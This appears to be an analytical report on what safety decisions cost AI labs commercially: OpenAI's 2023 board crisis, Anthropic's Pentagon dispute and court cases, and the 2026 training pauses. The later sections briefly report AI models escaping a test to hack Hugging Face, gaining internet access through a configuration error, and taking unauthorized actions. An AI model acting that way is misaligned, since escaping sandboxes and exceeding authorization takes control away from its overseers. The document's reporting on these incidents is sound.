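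OpenAI's revenue growth slowed around the time of the crisis. The research group Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the company's revenue and found that it grew 13.8-fold a year until the end of 2023 and 3.2-fold a year after that. But growth was bound to slow, because OpenAI had launched its paid ChatGPT subscription only in February 2023 and the fast period began from almost nothing. If revenue had kept growing 13.8-fold a year from $2 billion, Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2023, it would have reached about $28 billion a year later. Epoch AI's estimate of the early growth rate is also uncertain, with a range of 9.5 to 20.

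The other is market share. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 technology buyers and estimated that OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24%. Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024) noted that Menlo owns part of Anthropic. Menlo, quoted by Willison (2024), attributed the change to customers moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the latter became the best model available. Buyers who changed models cited "security and safety considerations" slightly more often than price or performance, but that phrase covers everything from leaked files to dangerous AI, so it doesn't show whether the board crisis influenced any of them.

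The crisis probably did make customers less dependent on OpenAI. Walmart held meetings to stress the use of its own platform, which can run models from several suppliers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS. Doug Merritt, chief executive of the networking company Aviatrix, immediately checked whether its AI tools depended on OpenAI. They didn't, and Aviatrix kept using ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify* (2024), Aviatrix's extract from the same report. A customer that can switch easily is worth less to OpenAI, even if it never switches. It is hard to say how much of this was new, since Walmart said it had always wanted tools that worked with many models, and in early 2024 the venture capital firm a16z found companies testing several models because the best one kept changing.

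### What investors would pay

According to *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* (Jones, 2023), Microsoft's shares fell from $373 to $367 within minutes of the announcement, then reached a record $378 during Monday's trading, after Nadella had hired Altman. Microsoft had 7.4 billion shares outstanding, so Friday's drop reduced its market value by about $45 billion. Its 49% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42 billion at the price of the planned share sale. Investors were probably also worried about the Microsoft products built on OpenAI's models, since otherwise the drop would mean they had briefly written off the entire stake.

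These price changes are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Jones' figures imply that the shares closed on Friday at about $369.50, so they had recovered some of the loss before Microsoft made any offer.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, reached a record share price on Monday because OpenAI was close to collapse and Microsoft looked likely to get most of OpenAI's staff without paying for the company. Microsoft gained $63 billion in value, nearly three quarters of the valuation investors had been about to give OpenAI. The rise in Microsoft's shares that day was therefore a sign of OpenAI's trouble, not evidence that investors had stopped worrying about it.

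The best test of what the crisis cost OpenAI itself was the employee share sale. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. During the crisis, Jones called this deal "effectively dead on arrival", and theCUBE Research guessed that OpenAI's valuation had fallen by at least half. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the crisis had delayed the sale, but that it closed in February 2024 at the same $86 billion valuation.

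| Date | Valuation | Transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $29 billion | Investors buy existing shares |
| November 2023 | $86 billion | Employee share sale, postponed by the crisis |
| February 2024 | $86 billion | The same sale closes |
| 2025 | $300 billion | Funding round led by SoftBank |
| August 2025 | $500 billion | Talks on another employee share sale |

The figure for early 2023 comes from OODA Loop and those for 2025 from Fortune (2025).

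OpenAI's unchanged $86 billion valuation could hide a small penalty, because its revenue had grown in the meantime. The valuation was about 66 times run-rate revenue in mid-October, but only 43 times the $2 billion that Epoch AI gives for the end of the year. But Thrive was completing a deal at a price set before the crisis, so that price is weak evidence of what a new investor would have paid. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly tops $1.6B* (2024) reported that by the turn of the year OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of at least $100 billion. Even that would have been only 50 times revenue, though such multiples usually fall as a company grows. Any discount investors applied for the crisis was too small to separate from ordinary changes in price.

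### Why the board believed the staff's threat

Altman told employees on 29 November that OpenAI hadn't lost any of them. The three researchers who resigned on the first day had come back, and so had Brockman. OpenAI had faced losing about nine in ten of its staff within a week. Murati testified in 2026 that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

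Money was one reason to take the employees' threat to leave seriously. Spread evenly over 770 people, $1 billion of share sales comes to about $1.3 million each, although in practice some would have sold far more than others. An engineer hoping to sell that much would have been better off staying if almost everyone else stayed. But if hundreds of her colleagues left, the buyers would back out and her shares would be worth little whether she stayed or not, so she might as well leave too. Once most employees had signed the letter, she had good reason to expect them to leave.

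Microsoft removed most of the risk of leaving OpenAI. Altman said afterwards that Microsoft had been ready to take everyone, and Nadella testified that it had made plans to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary, though he denied demanding Altman's return, ABC7 News reported. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left. Without such offers, 700 people couldn't all have found new jobs over a weekend.

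Many employees were also loyal to Altman, but loyalty and money both gave them reason to sign the letter, so it is impossible to say how much each mattered. Signing also carried little risk, because nobody would have to leave if the board gave in, and each signature made that more likely. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence that 700 of them would have gone to Microsoft.

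### Was the damage a cost of disorder or a cost of caution?

OpenAI didn't withhold any models during the crisis, so no customer left because a promised one failed to arrive. Investors and customers might still have feared that more cautious leadership would slow the company down, and early reports that Altman had moved too fast could have added to that fear. This may explain part of the fall in Microsoft's share price on Friday, before anyone knew that the staff would revolt. It doesn't explain why customers looked for the same models on Azure, or why they called Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and put safety at the centre of their new company.

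The reasons customers calmed down also suggest that disorder had worried them. In March 2024 Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CIO Dive that businesses seemed willing to let the episode go. He credited the partnership with Microsoft, the new directors' experience of running large companies and the end of the outside review. The delay to the share sale, the customers' hedging and the staff's threat to leave therefore resulted mostly from disorder.

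The directors made the disorder worse by not explaining the firing. They had expected a "seamless transition", and WilmerHale found that they acted hastily, without warning important partners or foreseeing that they would destabilize the company. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Shear, whom they had chosen, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Meyer (2023) observed in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* that twelve days after the firing, the company still hadn't explained it and Amazon's cloud chief was using the turmoil as a sales argument.

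But a better explanation might not have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever knew more about the case against Altman than almost anyone, because they had supplied much of it. Both signed the letter demanding his return, and Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因"缺乏信任"被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that Murati has since said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted. She distrusted Altman but still thought losing him would destroy the company. Publishing the evidence could have won over some customers and employees, but it wouldn't have restored the share sale or made Microsoft withdraw its offer.

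Those two pressures would have worked against the board even if it had fired Altman for refusing to delay a dangerous model and had explained this clearly. Employees would still have had shares to sell and jobs waiting at Microsoft.

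## What happened to Anthropic's business after it refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, even though the US government blacklisted the company in late February. Anthropic lost some business with government contractors and a contract that had paid it very little when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but it also gained many new app users. Sales of coding tools to businesses affected revenue far more than either the losses or the new users. A federal court suspended most of the punishment within a month, so nobody knows what the full ban would have cost.

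### Two refusals

Anthropic's losses are easier to trace to the position it took than OpenAI's were in its 2023 crisis. Anthropic's dispute was with a customer, and its chief executive kept his job, whereas OpenAI's crisis was a fight inside the company and most of the damage came from disorder.

Neither side disputes the basic facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without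 human control.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

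Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### The case for "any lawful use"

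The government's case rests on who should decide how the military uses its tools. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, 2026). On this view, Anthropic's bans were redundant where the law already forbade a use, and otherwise let a private company overrule officials who answer to voters.

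The Pentagon also had a practical argument. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that a supplier could disable an AI model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. Few commanders would accept that arrangement. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But it argues that a supplier creates serious uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

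Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

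The sabotage argument turned out to be weak. Anthropic's restrictions existed only on paper, because it could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The argument about who decides is much stronger, and Parnell's assurance doesn't settle it. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, it would have given up little by accepting the two bans, and Anthropic would have given up little by dropping them. The bans mattered because in a hard case someone would have to decide what counted as mass surveillance, and neither side wanted the other to do it.

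### What OpenAI agreed to instead

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified military work. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

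If OpenAI's description of its contract is right, the Pentagon was willing to discuss with OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei didn't believe the description, and called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal note that leaked. He later apologized for the note. Both companies' accounts are weak evidence of what the Pentagon may do under OpenAI's contract.

### How far did the ban reach?

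The cost to Anthropic depended almost entirely on how far the ban reached beyond the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped Amazon, which sells to the military, from renting computers to Anthropic. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called that reading "a death blow" in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

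Bullock and another lawyer, Peter Harrell, also said that Hegseth's legal powers were much narrower and covered only contractors' work for the Pentagon. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower too. Legally, it excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

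The scope also affects how to classify Anthropic's losses. Business it lost from the Pentagon itself is a cost of caution, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's safety terms. Business it lost from the Treasury, or from an aircraft maker acting on Hegseth's order, is a result of government retaliation.

### What Anthropic lost

The direct loss was tiny. Bloomberg Government's contracting records show that the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025. At its full value of $200 million, the agreement would have paid $100 million a year, or 0.7% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time. The State Department had just signed a deal worth $19,000, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, was paying $1.

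Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon formally ended its agreement with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued months later that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

The indirect losses were potentially much larger. The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers, though it expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defence. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026) reports that three deals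 fell through soon after the blacklisting and that other potential partners delayed talks. The State Department moved its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic.

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about being associated with it. That figure doesn't show how many left, and neither does the similar number of OpenAI customers who reportedly called Anthropic in 2023.

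In March, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. It told the district court that under the full ban on business with federal agencies and defence contractors, it expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected the full ban to reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

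Anthropic had a strong reason to stress the harm, because a company seeking an emergency court order has to show that it will suffer damage that money can't repair later. An estimate that runs from half of a revenue stream to all of it is also close to a guess. But executives sign such declarations under penalty of perjury, and the court noted that the government hadn't rebutted the figures. Trade associations for government contractors independently told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", although they too wanted the court to stop the ban.

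These were forecasts, and no published figure shows how much revenue Anthropic actually lost. In October, Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from these events, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That wording suggests large losses had not yet happened. Losing "multiple billions" would have seriously hurt a company with a run-rate of $14 billion. But Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so losing $3 billion would have cut that by less than a tenth.

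### Who signed up, and what they were worth

In the first week of March, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, according to the company, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Mathews (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that for a few days it was the most downloaded app of any kind in both the Apple and Android stores. App charts rank recent downloads, so a burst of curiosity can lift an app to the top even if few people keep using it. Claude's time in first place was brief, according to Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* (2026).

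Quartz also cites two figures from the research firm Sensor Tower. Claude's downloads rose 51% over the weekend of OpenAI's deal, and the number of people deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. The second figure covers only one day and doesn't show how many people usually delete the app. If one user in a thousand deleted it on a normal day, about four in a thousand did that day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

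Card payments are better evidence because they count people who paid. An analysis of about 28 million US consumers found that new paid subscriptions to Claude surged between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's public statement in late February. Former users also came back in record numbers that month. So the surge started before Trump's order and OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's stance may have attracted some of these customers, but the company had also just launched several popular products. The card data leave out business accounts and customers outside the US.

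At least some of the gain lasted, as Anthropic said its paid consumer subscriptions had more than doubled by mid-April. But consumers bring in little money compared with businesses. If seven million people signed up in that first week of March and 5% of them went on to pay $20 a month, they would bring in $84 million a year, slightly less than the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid.

### Why revenue kept rising

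| Date | Run-rate revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than $30 billion | |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | $965 billion |

The revenue figures come from Anthropic, as reported by Quartz, Bloomberg Government and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). The last of these notes that the company didn't specify which part of May it had scaled up. The May valuation comes from a $65 billion funding round described in Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

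Growth sped up after the ban. If run-rate revenue had kept rising at the pace of January and February, it would have reached about $24 billion by May, roughly half the actual figure. Quarterly revenue provides a check that doesn't rely on the later run-rates. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first three months of the year. At the run-rates in the table, January and February would have brought in about $1.9 billion combined, leaving about $2.9 billion for March, or $35 billion at an annual rate. Sales therefore seem to have jumped in March, while contractors were reviewing their use of Claude.

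Coding tools probably explain most of this growth. Quartz calls it "mostly an enterprise story" and names Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, as a major driver. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled between February and mid-April, to over 1,000. One startup executive told Bloomberg Government that virtually every company that builds software did business with Anthropic. Programmers who hand whole tasks to an AI agent use far more computing power than those who ask it occasional questions. Customers who pay by usage then get much bigger bills, so revenue can multiply without many new customers.

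By June, an early investor in Anthropic was telling Axios that companies were beginning to notice how much they spent on Claude. The investor considered this a risk to Anthropic's revenue. Businesses that complained about the bill but kept paying it were presumably doing so because they wanted the product, not because they admired the company.

The dispute could still have helped Anthropic with some business customers. A programmer who started using Claude at home in March might have asked for it at work, and a bank might have liked a supplier that stuck to its terms under pressure. No public data separate these customers from the rest, and Anthropic was already growing very fast before the dispute became a crisis.

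The ban was also never fully in force for long. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a measure while a case continues. When the government later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, she replied that the rise reflected her injunction. That is a fair point about the April and May figures, but it doesn't explain the growth in March. Few large customers, however, could have cancelled their contracts and moved their software to another model in under four weeks.

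### Investors disagreed about the refusal

Fortune's Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors in early March and found them divided. J.D. Russell, of Alpha Funds, respected the company's positions but was disappointed that it had aired national security matters in public. He argued that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme, of Amerocap, "did not agree" with Anthropic. Patrick Hable, of 3 Comma Capital, expected the dispute to be a "net positive", with contracts lost but "millions of supporters won", and said Amodei had done the right thing even if the dispute did not prove to be a net positive.

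Six of more than 270 investors is a small sample, and the investors with the most at stake said little in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited by Mathews. Several investors told Bloomberg Government that some venture capitalists kept quiet even when they disagreed, because Anthropic was the best company in their portfolios and Amodei firmly controlled its direction. One said some backers feared the refusal would make the company look anti-American.

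Russell didn't expect much damage, since the Pentagon was "really just one contract". But investors also had to consider the small chance that Hegseth would enforce his post literally. A 5% chance of destroying a company worth $380 billion would be an expected loss of $19 billion, almost a hundred times the full value of the contract.

By May that danger had receded, and investors valued Anthropic at two and a half times its February valuation. Run-rate revenue had grown even faster, so the valuation fell from about 27 times revenue to about 21 times. That drop could reflect political risk as well as the usual decline in the multiple as a company grows, but the new price was still very optimistic. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify it, at least seven times the run-rate in May.

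### Two courts, opposite rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage those systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Lin. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" while the country was at war. From then on Anthropic could work with other agencies but not with the Pentagon.

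On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her evidence came from the government's own behaviour. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but couldn't order everyone else to boycott Anthropic.

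The dispute continued after the ruling. In early September, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, as Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* (2026) reported. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

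The judges disagreed mainly about whether intent mattered. The 2018 law covers suppliers that might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA, a technology industry group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress was targeting deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If the ruling stands, any lab that sells to the Pentagon and insists on safety terms risks losing the sale and having the Pentagon bar its contractors from using the lab's models in their military work.

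On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November Morse thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

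### The export controls of June 2026

In June, while the lawsuits continued, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers to make sure it complied, Business Standard reported. Unlike the Pentagon's actions, the export limits took products away from ordinary customers, but only briefly. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

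Nobody has published an estimate of the sales Anthropic lost as a result, and any loss was too small to show amid its rapid growth that summer. The restrictions covered only two of its models, and customers could have switched to another version of Claude.

It is also unclear whether the controls count as government retaliation. Anthropic's prospectus lists them alongside the Pentagon dispute, but a government worried about a powerful model might restrict its export regardless of which company made it. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to step in. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, and that foreign customers might gradually move to alternatives from their own countries. A foreign customer who leaves Anthropic to avoid depending on the US government would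 have the same reason to leave any other American lab.

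## Do customers leave when a lab pauses training or holds back a model?

No public figures show customers leaving a lab because it paused training or held back a model in 2026. A few weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause, demand for its new model was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. But OpenAI's sales seem to have stopped growing in October and November, just after it withheld a model it had planned to launch in October. This is the most likely example of caution hurting a lab's sales, though a shortage of computers or strong releases from rivals could also explain it.

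### Why a training pause takes months to reach customers

Labs build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns tasks by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The lab then tests the model and starts selling it.

Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical lab, sells $1 billion of AI a month, 6% of it to programmers who switch to the best available model within days. In August it pauses training for two weeks on a model due in December. The programmers have no reason to leave until December, when the model arrives two weeks late. If a rival is selling a model better than Oxbow's current one by then, Oxbow loses half a month of their spending, or $30 million. If no rival has a better model, or if Oxbow's engineers make up the lost time during testing, the programmers all stay.

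Now suppose Oxbow finishes the model on time, but the model fails a safety test and Oxbow holds it back for two months. If the rival's model is already on sale, the programmers can leave on the first day of the delay, and Oxbow would lose two months of their spending, or $120 million. Oxbow also loses any new business the model would have brought in.

The pauses of August and September 2026 are therefore very unlikely to have reduced sales in the quarter that ended on 30 September. Only customers who plan ahead, such as a business choosing a supplier for the next two years, had a reason to react that early.

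### What stopped and what stayed on sale

| Lab and date | What it held back | For how long | What customers could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a safer version came out | Other Claude models |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run | Existing models, then GPT-6 Astra from early September |
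| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Existing models, plus the new GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer version was out by November | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | All current Claude models |

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, to selected organizations. It released a safer version in June, and an Anthropic product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

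Anthropic's other models sold extremely well in the meantime. Its third-quarter revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or 2.4 times the first quarter's revenue. So Anthropic's sales grew much faster in the quarter when it was holding back Mythos than in the next one. They might have grown even faster if everyone could have bought Mythos. But as long as no rival sold an equivalent, customers couldn't get one elsewhere, so Anthropic was giving up new sales rather than losing existing customers.

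OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

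OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so most customers probably learned of it after it had ended. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't mention lost sales. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers had continued.

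Astra went on sale in early September, about a month after OpenAI slowed its release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September people were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the $200 plan, to protect capacity for existing ones. Any customers put off by the slowdown would have been hard to notice among so many new ones.

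Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause on 1 September. After its models took unauthorized actions during tests, it stopped some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Customers were more likely to notice the halt in feature development than the training pause, because new features usually reach them sooner than new models do. Fortune (2026) reported that both labs were preparing share listings at the time and competing to look careful. Each therefore had a reason to describe its pauses in ways that reassured investors.

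OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ChatGPT and the interface that businesses use to build on OpenAI's models kept working normally. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that OpenAI would begin a new training run rather than restart the one in which the incident happened. Losing that work could delay a later model by longer than the eleven-day pause. Yet OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same week.

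OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers much more directly. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but it did things that nobody had authorized, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, the people most likely to want a model that could work longer on its own.

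According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra. By November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Customers therefore waited at most two months for the improvement, and in the meantime they had GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old.

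### Which customers worried about a slowdown?

In September 2026, The Information reported that the labs' pledges to slow down had unsettled some of their startup customers (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*). Those pledges went beyond the pauses already under way. For example, Altman had written in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" on safety until the industry agreed on shared standards (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

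Startups have more reason than most customers to worry about delays to the next model. A bank that uses Claude to summarize documents can keep using the current version for another year. A startup whose AI bookkeeper gets 80% of accounts right may be counting on the next model to reach 95%, and may run out of money if that model is six months late.

The startups may have worried about sales as well as delay. Hornstein noted that the pledges had also alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks of AI. Some of those people are the startups' customers, who may hesitate to buy a product built on AI after hearing an AI company warn about the technology.

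No public data show what the startups did next. Switching between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have helped much, since both had promised to slow down. The startups could have added Google as a second supplier or tried open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model that runs on two desktop computers (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15*). A startup that tested it that month might have been worried about delays or just wanted to cut its bill.

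Some startups may have stayed with OpenAI and bargained for a discount. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge even if few businesses adopt them.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

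OpenAI disclosed its first pause in the third quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That averages $3.3 billion a month, while an annual run-rate of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. If sales grew steadily and reached that level by September, they rose by about 28% a month during the quarter. Even if sales then stayed flat until the end of the year, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third.

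OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Idle computers still cost money during a training pause, so that loss could include part of the cost of the pauses, which counting lost customers would miss.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra fits the timing of the slowdown well, because sales stopped growing at about the time the model should have given customers a reason to spend more. The fit is weaker at the end of the period. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November, but the run-rate still hadn't risen at the end of that month. The new model might have needed longer to bring in business, especially from companies that test a model for weeks before paying for it.

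### What else could have held sales back?

A change in accounting made the slowdown look worse than it was. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's run-rate was $70 billion. Sources later said that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion therefore gives a false fall of 29%. But accounting doesn't explain why the run-rate stayed flat for two months if OpenAI calculated both $50 billion figures the same way.

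The difference in accounting also affects comparisons between the labs. If the same ratio held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, which is much closer to Anthropic's $16.8 billion.

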